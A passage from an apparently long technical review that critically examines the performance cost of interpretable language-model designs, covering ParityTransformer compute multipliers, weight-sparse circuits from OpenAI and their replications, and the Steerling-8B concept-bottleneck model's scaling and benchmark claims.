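| 1.3B dense | 3.0B | 2.828 | 29.3% |
| 1.3B ParityTransformer | 20B | 2.808 | 31.1% |
| 1.3B ParityTransformer, auxiliary losses | 20B | 2.842 | 26.4% |
| 203M dense | 2.13B | 3.135 | 22.9% |
| 203M ParityTransformer, two levels | 20B | 3.158 | 21.9% |
| 203M ParityTransformer, three levels | 20B | 3.133 | 23.3% |

They give a multiplier of 8 to 14 for models with 1.3 billion parameters but don't show the calculation. The lower end matches the product calculated earlier from token count and training time at that size (6.7 × 1.22). The same product for the small two-level model is about 14 (9.4 × 1.47). If they got the range this way, its upper end comes from the smaller model, and 8 is the only direct measurement at 1.3 billion parameters.

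Both multipliers compare models whose losses match only approximately. The dense model's loss is 0.020 nats higher than the ParityTransformer's at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.023 nats lower at 203 million. Each difference is equivalent to about 12% in compute on the scaling curve used earlier. An exact match would lower the multiplier at 1.3 billion parameters from 8 to about 7 and raise the one at 203 million from 14 to about 16.

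The learning-rate schedule matters more. The learning rate normally falls toward the end of training, and loss usually drops noticeably as it does. Mack and colleagues first planned a dense run of 26 billion tokens and stopped it after 6.82 billion, when its loss came within 1% of the target but the learning rate had not yet started to fall. A second run, planned for 3 billion tokens with a slightly different peak learning rate, reached a similar loss with less than half the data. If they had used the first run, the multiplier would have been 3.6.

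The baseline for the large model is a completed run, which is the fairer choice because the ParityTransformer also completed its schedule. The only baseline for the small model is a run stopped early, at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens. A completed run would probably have needed fewer tokens, so the small model's multiplier of 14 may be a serious underestimate. Because the baselines differ in this way, the multipliers of 14 for the small model and 8 for the large one don't reliably show that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

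The dense model with 1.3 billion parameters is also undertrained. It was trained on 2.3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for making the best use of compute is about 20. A dense model that followed this rule, with about 440 million parameters and 9 billion training tokens, would use the same compute and probably reach a lower loss. The ParityTransformer was trained on 15 tokens per parameter, which is much closer to the rule. Comparing it with the best dense model for each compute budget would therefore probably give a multiplier above 8.

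We also can't infer much about lower losses from a match with a briefly trained dense model, which could have kept improving for a long time. On the same scaling curve, 6.7 times as much training would lower the dense model's loss from 2.83 to about 2.5, so the gap at equal data would be about 0.3 nats. This is a rough estimate, because Mack and colleagues don't report a dense model trained on 20 billion tokens. They also don't show whether a ParityTransformer could reach a loss of 2.5 with more training.

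### What the extra compute buys

Most of the interpretability results come from the version with two auxiliary losses. One favours features that discriminate between inputs by rewarding strengths that vary a lot from token to token. The other trains the bottleneck to reproduce its input accurately. Together they raise the model's loss from 2.808 to 2.842 nats. Offsetting that increase would take about 22% more compute on the scaling curve, so the model in the interpretability tests has a multiplier closer to 10. It also scores below the dense model on LAMBADA, while the version without these losses scores above it.

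Compared with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense model, the ParityTransformer did slightly better at detecting known properties with a few units, but worse on automated explanations. It had a clearer advantage on *feature absorption*, a failure in which a unit for a general property stops firing when a more specific unit takes over. For example, a unit for words beginning with S might fire on "sun" and "sea" but not on "snake", because a snake unit already carries that information. Anyone relying on the general unit would miss such cases for no visible reason. Mack and colleagues found almost no absorption in the ParityTransformer.

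Fixed directions may have a real benefit, which is that they make absorption harder. Training can tilt a sparse autoencoder's snake direction to include "begins with S", so that the autoencoder uses one fewer active unit. The ParityTransformer's directions can't change this way, but absorption is still possible because training can reorganise the hidden states around them.

The researchers tested control by editing a few active features to change a prediction, for example from "she" to "he" after the name of an occupation. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than sparse autoencoders on all three tasks, but the editing rules favoured it. Replacing one active feature with another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer but as two in an autoencoder, where the researchers had to switch one unit off and another on. One of the tasks also had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run.

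Steering had a weak effect on both models. A language-model judge rated how far the text had moved towards a chosen concept on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0.5 meant very subtle hints. The ParityTransformer peaked at about 0.23 and the dense model with an autoencoder at about 0.18. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed fluent under stronger steering than the dense model's. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model at only one, because that was what worked best for each, so the difference may have more to do with the steering method than with the features.

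Mack and colleagues also tested whether features can trace a behaviour back to its training data. They taught a small ParityTransformer to write "confidential" after "deploy", then searched 12,900 documents for the 100 that contained this pairing. Its features did about as well as an autoencoder's, and no method was very accurate. The model's features are more practical to use because they are built into every layer, while an autoencoder must be trained separately for each layer.

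### Sparse neurons that save compute

In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reports that language models with sparse activations reach lower perplexity than dense models trained with the same amount of compute. His design uses a mixture-of-experts layer in which each expert is a single neuron.

The layer finds its active neurons without running the others. A small gating network compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers and uses them to score 100 rows and 100 columns of a grid. Each of the 10,000 neurons in the grid gets its score from its row and column, so 200 scores are enough to rank them all. The layer keeps the best 8 neurons. In a model with about 4 billion parameters, each layer has 16 such grids, so 128 of its 160,000 neurons are active for each token. The output is

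$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} g_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot z)\, w^{\text{out}}_i,$$

where z is the hidden state, $g_i$ is the neuron's score, and the two vectors w are its input and output weights. The neurons have no activation function of their own. Once the network has chosen them, the rest of the layer is ordinary linear algebra, which should make it easier to analyse.

Schug compared this layer with two kinds of dense layer and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer at four compute budgets, trying several model sizes for each. The new layer beat the dense layers at every budget. He had tuned the training settings on a dense model, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour the new layer. Adding a standard activation function to its neurons made it worse. With ReLU, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 21.1 in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, a difference of 0.15 nats.

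This is compatible with the ParityTransformer's high multiplier because the two designs restrict different things. Every active neuron in Schug's layer takes the full hidden state as input, so information doesn't have to pass through a small set of features first. His models also have many more parameters than dense models that use the same compute, so they need more memory. Schug counts arithmetic operations, not training time, and acknowledges that current hardware is much better suited to dense layers. His training runs are also small, and the largest used about a quarter of the compute that Mack and colleagues used for their 3-billion-token dense run.

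There is much less evidence on interpretability than on performance. Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and compared the sets of neurons that different words activated. The set for "dog" was close to those for other animals, and the set for the name "Max" was close to those for other names. The set for "wore" had no close or meaningful neighbours. When he replaced the neuron scores for one noun with those for another in phrases such as "The turtle was", the model's prediction shifted part of the way towards the adjective it predicted for the new noun.

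These results show that similar words use similar neurons, which could also be true of a dense network. Schug doesn't make the same comparisons in a dense model or test whether individual neurons have clear meanings. He cites research that found neurons in sparser mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things, but Korznikov and colleagues cite other work in which the active units of such models still have mixed meanings. Comparing explanation scores for Schug's neurons with those for a dense model trained with the same compute would show whether sparsity designed to save compute also makes a network easier to interpret.

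## Training language models with sparse weights

Sparse weights restrict which parts of a hidden state each unit can use, whereas codebooks and top-k layers restrict the form of the hidden state itself. In a transformer with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, an ordinary feedforward neuron reads from and writes to all of them. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero, the neuron reads from about 20 and writes to about 20. It can't easily read a feature spread over hundreds of coordinates, so sparse weights favor keeping each feature in a few. The hidden state can still carry as much information as before, so any rise in loss comes mainly from limits on what the network can compute.

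Sparse weights also make it practical to count the connections that produce a behaviour. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used that count to measure how much a network's loss increases as its circuits become simpler. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at ICML in 2026.

### Holding weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, mostly with eight layers, and are trained on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so one can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough. The network starts dense and loses connections steadily over the first half of training.

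Gao and colleagues add a milder limit on activations. They keep only the largest quarter of the values wherever a block reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back. This improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but stricter limits eventually made it worse.

One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The sparsest models have only 0.9 million nonzero weights, so the published counts evidently exclude the table. The table is easy to interpret, but some of the models' performance comes from it.

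Each of the 20 test tasks offers two possible continuations. In one task, the code sets a variable to either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between ".add" and "+=". A *node* is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to a residual coordinate, and an *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To isolate a circuit, the researchers learn an on-off switch for each node, training for both low task loss and few active nodes. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

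### A circuit for closing quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. To choose correctly, a model has to find the opening mark and copy its type.

In the circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, two neurons in the first feedforward layer process the opening quotation mark and write two signals to the residual stream. The first signal is positive for either kind of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the final token, where a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value a single one.

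The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their edges play no part in this task. The researchers think 41 is still few enough for someone to find the circuit without having the task in mind.

Circuits for harder tasks are messier. To choose between "]" and "]]" at the end of a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text and compares the average with a threshold. The six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers could still use this explanation to predict an error and test for it: in a very long nested list, the average should fall too low and the model should close only one bracket. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

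This is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, though it covers one task. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits this way. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### The frontier between loss and circuit size

The 16-fold difference in circuit size reported earlier holds at every task loss Gao and colleagues tried. They also varied the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights. In their plot, the number of nonzero weights ranges from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, the pretraining loss from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats, and the average circuit size from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

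At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser raises the loss and shrinks the circuits. The full range in loss is 0.4 nats, equivalent to a 49% rise in perplexity, but it reflects differences in model size as well as sparsity. It therefore doesn't show how much the loss rises with each halving of the nonzero weights, whereas the formula for sparse activations gives the rise for each halving of the active neurons.

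Widening a model while keeping the nonzero count fixed improves both loss and interpretability. The same number of connections can then go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them. This fits the prediction from the toy models that widening a network can make it more readable. More training data is less satisfactory because it lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. A sparse model trained longer to match a dense one may therefore lose some of its advantage in interpretability.

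The improvement with width has not continued to large models either. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small with 26.77 million nonzero weights. It reached a loss of 3.45 nats on educational web text. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the model can't have relied on those circuits. However, about 32% of the model's weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest OpenAI models, and it had no limit on activations. The failure may be due more to mild sparsity than to the model's size.

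### What the compute estimate covers

The multiplier of 100 to 1,000, for both training and inference (running the finished model), comes from one sentence in Gao and colleagues' list of limitations. They give no calculation for it, so it is rougher than the ParityTransformer's multiplier of 8 to 14.

Much of the extra computation probably comes from multiplying by zero. A graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in units that need regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When zeros are scattered through a matrix, a program can either use the fast units and process all the zeros, or skip the zeros and use units that are about 16 times slower. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the first option does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one, a factor as large as the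 top of the estimate.

Training adds further waste because it computes a gradient for every weight, including those that are zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement in the training method and the software, but they don't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones. Even a specialised chip would need space for wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit. The multiplier therefore largely reflects hardware and training methods. Counting only useful multiplications would give a much smaller penalty.

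### Starting from a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the inefficiency either with better training techniques or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction with *bridges*, which translate between the hidden states of a dense model and those of a sparse model with the same number of layers.

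A bridge before every attention and feedforward block maps the dense model's state to the sparse model's and back. The researchers train the bridges together with the sparse model. Part of the objective penalizes differences between each mapped state and the real one. Another part uses hybrids, in which one model runs up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers from the mapped state, and penalizes differences between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.

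Researchers can then find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it and translate the change to the dense model. In a test on a four-layer dense model, they took a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its single-quote value. When they translated this change to the dense model, its probability of producing a closing single quote rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True" and add a colon, worked less well.

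These two hand-picked edits show that the dense model responds to the translated signals as expected, but not that it computes its answers by the same steps as the sparse model. Bridges also still require someone to train a sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the compute this takes by training the sparse model only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix W of a dense model as a product AB of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a second model. Each unit between A and B reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as part of a circuit. When they replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small with these products, the loss was 3.90 nats. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, almost the same as the loss of their sparse-trained model with an equal number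 of nonzero weights.

This took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training, though the smaller figure excludes the original training of GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits also passed the removal test on all four tasks. The researchers warn that such a unit may still interact with others or have several meanings. As with codebooks, fine-tuning changes the model, so the circuits belong to a modified copy.

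### Do pruned circuits describe the model?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using short English stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though the result was less clear on one of the three tasks than on the other two. But it also found that a pruned circuit can be small, readable and accurate while misrepresenting how the full model works.

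In one experiment, the researcher used pruning to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in sentences where the model should choose "he" or "she". Pruning found one with only about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing the pronoun. Searching over thousands of nodes is itself a kind of training, so it can produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

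Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and still worked because the circuit had kept only value channels that respond to names. Some nodes also changed their meaning, including one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

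The third kind of failure appeared on new prompts. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The researcher pruned only with pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. On same-gender pairs, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave it a probability near zero.

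Part of the problem comes from normalisation layers. Removing nodes makes the hidden state smaller, so the final normalisation layer amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When the researcher fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This only partly solved the problem, because the circuits then generalised better in one model but worse in another.

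The replication replaced the values of deleted nodes with zeros instead of the averages that Gao and colleagues used, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher acknowledged that averages might be more faithful. The criticism also concerns the pruning method, so it doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues had already partly conceded this objection in their appendix. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, which replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs. They give some weight to the finding that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins its performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but they could still play a different role in the full model than in the circuit. The failure on long bracketed lists is better evidence against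 the objection because it occurred in the full model. Researchers who decompose weights into components have had the same problem with pruning. One suggested remedy is to remove random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

Comparisons of circuit size also depend on whether one counts edges or nodes. A circuit in a sparse model can have few edges simply because the whole model has few. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found this in image classifiers, where removing 70% or 90% of the weights left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. But when Zhang limited amplification by the normalisation layers and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage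 points more.

Zhang removed weights from models after training, and the resulting models may have little in common with language models trained with sparse weights. The replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models on two tasks, so the advantage is probably real. However, the 16-fold figure is based on edge counts and likely overstates how much less a person has to understand.

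### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights on ordinary text, using the full model instead of pruned circuits. Its pipeline removes one feedforward weight and records where the predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".

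To check the function, the pipeline keeps the weight only where the function is true. This must undo at least 75% of the change in loss caused by removing it everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the function is false must undo no more than 25%. The function must also be true on no more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions that fit almost anything.

| Model | Weights passing on one new sample | Passing reliably on ten |
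|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, same architecture as the replication's | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the column for one new sample. Under the stricter test, the sparse rates fall by about half and the dense rates fall nearly to zero. The absolute rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

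Sparse models did best on their most important weights, about a quarter of which passed reliably. Dense models have very few weights that matter much individually, because each function is spread over many weights. A single weight is therefore a poor unit for explaining a dense model, so the comparison favours sparse models.

The explanations are also shallow. Most of the functions check for one particular token, and few check more than two or three neighbouring tokens. They predict when a weight matters but not what it does. Some weights may go unexplained only because a short Python function can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The method can still add detail to the description of a neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers in general, but its nine input weights have separate explanations, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit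 numbers.

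## Forcing predictions through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, people choose what each unit means before training, instead of having to work it out afterwards as they do with codes, sparse neurons and sparse weights. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design for image classifiers in 2020. One stage scores the concepts, and a second predicts the answer from those scores.

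*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) includes a test on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes as the concepts. An ordinary classifier misclassified about 17.5% of the photographs. A concept bottleneck misclassified about 24% when its two stages were trained separately and about 20% when they were trained together. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary model. The concepts there were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, so they probably left out very little that mattered, and less than the bird attributes did.

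### How information leaks into a concept

Suppose a classifier has a single concept, "hooked beak", and must tell eagles from hawks. Both have hooked beaks and are equally common. If the concept's unit can only be on or off, it is on for every bird, so the second stage can do no better than give each class a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

If the unit can take any value between 0 and 1, training could settle on 0.95 for eagles and 0.85 for hawks. The unit would look perfectly accurate when checked against its label, because it is well above 0.5 whenever the beak is hooked. But a second stage that splits the scores at 0.90 would identify every bird. The explanation for both answers would still be "hooked beak", which doesn't show how the model told eagles from hawks.

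Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described this kind of leakage in 2021. Training both stages together encourages it, because the loss on the final answer pushes the concept scores to carry any information that improves that answer. Training the stages separately removes this pressure, since the second stage learns from the true concept labels. The bird results are consistent with this explanation, but the separately trained model was also at a disadvantage because its second stage had not been trained on the imperfect scores that the first stage produced.

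Designers must therefore choose between a strict bottleneck, which discards any information the list of concepts doesn't cover, and a looser one, which may keep that information under the wrong concept's name. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos found that methods with similar accuracy differ widely in how well their units match the concepts they stand for. So if a concept bottleneck performs as well as an ordinary model, it may have a very good list of concepts, or it may be leaking information that the list doesn't cover.

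One solution is to give information that the named concepts miss its own unlabeled channel. Concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, do this and penalize overlap between the named and unnamed channels. The penalty makes the named units less likely to encode extra information. However, predictions no longer depend on named concepts alone.

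### Concept layers in language models

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a bird classifier. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by building concept bottlenecks for narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories or telling good reviews from bad ones, with concepts written by ChatGPT. They reported accuracy competitive with ordinary models. But a news sorter can classify many stories by recognising topics such as sport and business, and Madsen and colleagues argue that such lists are far too narrow for training a general language model.

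Other groups did not name the concepts in advance. In the Backpack language model, which John Hewitt and colleagues published in 2023, each word has several learned "sense" vectors, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a GPT-2 with 124 million, or 37% more. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Both designs make predictions easier to interpret, but a person still has to decide what each vector stands for.

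### The three parts of Steerling's hidden state

Steerling-8B is a much larger attempt with concept names chosen in advance. Madsen's team works at Guide Labs, which is building a product around the model, so the company benefits if the performance penalty is small. All the measurements of Steerling below are Guide Labs' own, though it has published several that are unfavorable to the model.

The list of concepts came from a labelling system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the tags were grouped into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model was then trained to label the whole training set, passage by passage. In a blind test, people rated how well a name fitted the words most associated with a concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings are decent evidence that the names make sense, but they don't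 show that the labels on individual passages are right.

The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. It splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept. Each weight is the model's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, works the same way with 101,196 further concepts that have no labels, so they can come to represent anything during training. The residual, ε, is everything left over. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

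Because the output layer is linear, the score of a candidate token y splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for y. The known part splits further into one term per concept, so a user can read off how much "state elections" added to the score of "ballot".

Training combines the language-modelling loss with three others. The concept loss compares the model's estimates with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole passage and doesn't say which words express the concept, so the module first combines its estimates $p_t$ for the separate tokens:

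$$p_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

Estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for three tokens give 0.6 for the passage. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. This leaves less for the residual. An independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts.

To discourage leakage, the module sometimes uses the true labels during training instead of its own estimates, much as in the separate training of Koh's group. Madsen and colleagues tested this in two runs of a model whose backbone (the transformer without the concept module) has 1.5 billion parameters. The share of true labels fell from 100% to 50% in the first run and to zero in the second. Both runs performed equally well, but they differed when a language model was used to rate how well the words that each concept promotes fit the concept's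 name. The rating was about 3.7 out of 5 for the first run and 2.6 for the second.

That is roughly what leakage would look like, since the concept vectors stayed useful for prediction but matched their names less well. In Steerling-8B, the team cut the share to zero only in *mid-training*, a shorter second stage on a different mix of text, and the rating stayed at about 3.8. The concepts' meanings may be fairly stable once training has established them. But none of the team's four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly. The independence measure would miss a "hooked beak" unit that also encoded the species, as long as the unknown concepts didn't encode the species too.

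### A bottleneck with a way round it

The residual is $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the three parts always add up to $h$. The output layer of the finished model therefore receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without the module. The module comes after the transformer's 32 layers, so those layers are unrestricted, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand them.

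This model has a complete bypass, so by the earlier information-theoretic argument, the smallest possible loss gap is zero. Any penalty has to come from other sources. The extra losses pull the hidden state towards shapes that suit the concepts. Random dropout removes some of the residual during training to push useful information into the concepts. The module also uses parameters and compute that could have gone into a larger transformer.

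Removing the residual turns the design into a real bottleneck, at least for the last step. When the team tried this in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.36 with the residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's improvement over guessing. The team kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how the performance gap would grow in a larger model.

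Two other tests suggest that the number of unknown concepts wasn't the problem. Raising it from three to five times the number of named concepts brought no measurable gain. Compressing the unknown vectors, which makes them about 15 times smaller at the size of Steerling-8B, didn't hurt performance either. Compression did lower the share of the prediction that the team credits to concepts from about 0.90 to 0.80, because the compressed vectors can't represent as much of the hidden state and the residual has to represent the rest. These tests all kept the residual, though, and more or richer unknown concepts might well help without it.

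The result without the residual is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a module with only the known and unknown parts. They reported that models with and without the module had nearly overlapping learning curves on an average of five benchmarks and only a modest difference in loss, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax". The two experiments may have differed in some important detail. The later one tests the residual more cleanly because it changes nothing else.

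### Is the penalty fixed?

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module to measure how the penalty changes with scale. *Autoregressive* models, like the models in the earlier sections, predict each token from the ones before it. *Diffusion* models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Steerling is a diffusion model that fills in one 64-token block after another.

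The backbones ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The team set four compute budgets for each kind of model, trained several sizes at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each. They then fitted a power law to the four estimates and a second formula, which includes an irreducible loss, to all the runs.

| Model | Compute budgets (operations) | Loss exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
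|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

In the team's fits, the module shifts the exponent, and its penalty shrinks as compute grows. The team concludes that the module causes "a small, fixed per-backbone offset", but a shift in the exponent can't produce a fixed gap in loss. With an exponent lower by 0.010, the autoregressive concept model's loss falls by an extra 2.3% relative to the plain model each time compute grows tenfold. For diffusion models, the extra fall is 4.3%.

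This trend can't continue for long, although it would be better than a fixed penalty. If the autoregressive concept model started with a loss 5% higher than the ordinary model's, it would catch up with about 130 times as much compute and then pull further ahead indefinitely. The estimates of irreducible loss are also implausible. Irreducible loss should depend mainly on how unpredictable the text is, yet adding the module lowers it by about 0.7 nats in both kinds of model. If that were right, a large enough concept model would have half the perplexity of the best possible ordinary one. The intervals are wide and overlap in both pairs, so it is more likely that the fits can't estimate the irreducible loss precisely.

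The team offers a sensible reason for the steeper curves. Every model has the same list of concepts, which is very large relative to the smallest models. The module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. By the team's formula, the module multiplies the compute per token by about 2.9 in the smallest model, about 1.3 at 200 million parameters and only about 1.03 in Steerling-8B. On the plain autoregressive curve, a factor of 1.3 raises the loss by about 1.6% at a given compute budget. Part of the penalty therefore comes from overhead that shrinks as models grow. Extending the curve past the point where that overhead has faded would assume improvements that can't recur.

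The comparison is also weak because it covers a narrow range of compute. The budgets in the sweep differ by a factor of about 50, although the team describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The models with concepts start at a higher budget because the smallest ones gave unreliable estimates. Plain and concept models overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The team plots the losses but doesn't state the gap in nats, so there is no compute multiplier to compare with the ParityTransformer's 8 to 14.

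For diffusion models, the exponent also depends on how the loss is calculated. The team tried four methods on the same plain models, and the exponent ranged from −0.071 to −0.039, a wider spread than the 0.019 shift they attribute to the module. They used the same method for both models in each pair, so the comparison is fair, but the size of the shift might change under another method.

It is also unclear what the concept models were doing in the last phase of training, which determines the reported losses. Madsen and colleagues set one training parameter to 1 in that phase, but two appendices explain this setting differently. According to one, the module always replaced its unknown part with the exact remainder of the hidden state. According to the other, the module relied fully on its own prediction of the unknown part. With the exact remainder, the output layer would have received nearly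 the whole hidden state even when dropout removed the residual, so the task would have been much easier.

The sweep shows no sign that the penalty grows over a tenfold range of compute when the model has a complete bypass around the concepts. It does not show how the penalty of a strict bottleneck would change with scale.

### Steerling-8B's loss and benchmark scores

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 250 times the largest budget in the sweep, and reached a loss of 2.72 nats. The formula with an irreducible loss, fitted only to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted 2.61. That is 0.11 nats too low, so perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. The simple power law predicted 2.25, an error more than four times as large in nats, which confirms that the steep power laws shouldn't be extended this far.

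A prediction within 0.11 nats is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't show that the penalty is small, because it compares a concept model with other concept models. The predicted loss of 2.61 is lower than 2.66, the irreducible loss that the team estimated for plain diffusion models. If both estimates were right, Steerling-8B should have had a lower loss than a plain diffusion model of any size. Measuring the penalty would require a comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, trained in the same way on the same text, and that comparison is missing.

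The company instead compares its model's benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Each score is a percentage averaged over seven tests.

| Model | Average, seven tests | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
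| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean of its six peers. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of the maths tests; it trails both on the other five. Mid-training included a lot of maths, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 14.0 to 44.4. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, 26% below the mean of 45.4 for five peers.

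These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module. The peers had more compute and different data. Steerling-8B's training schedule also hid too many tokens in the later stages, and its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before mid-training reversed the drop. The benchmarks show that a model with this module can be reasonably capable, but not how much better the same model would have been without it.

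### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each prediction that goes through concepts as

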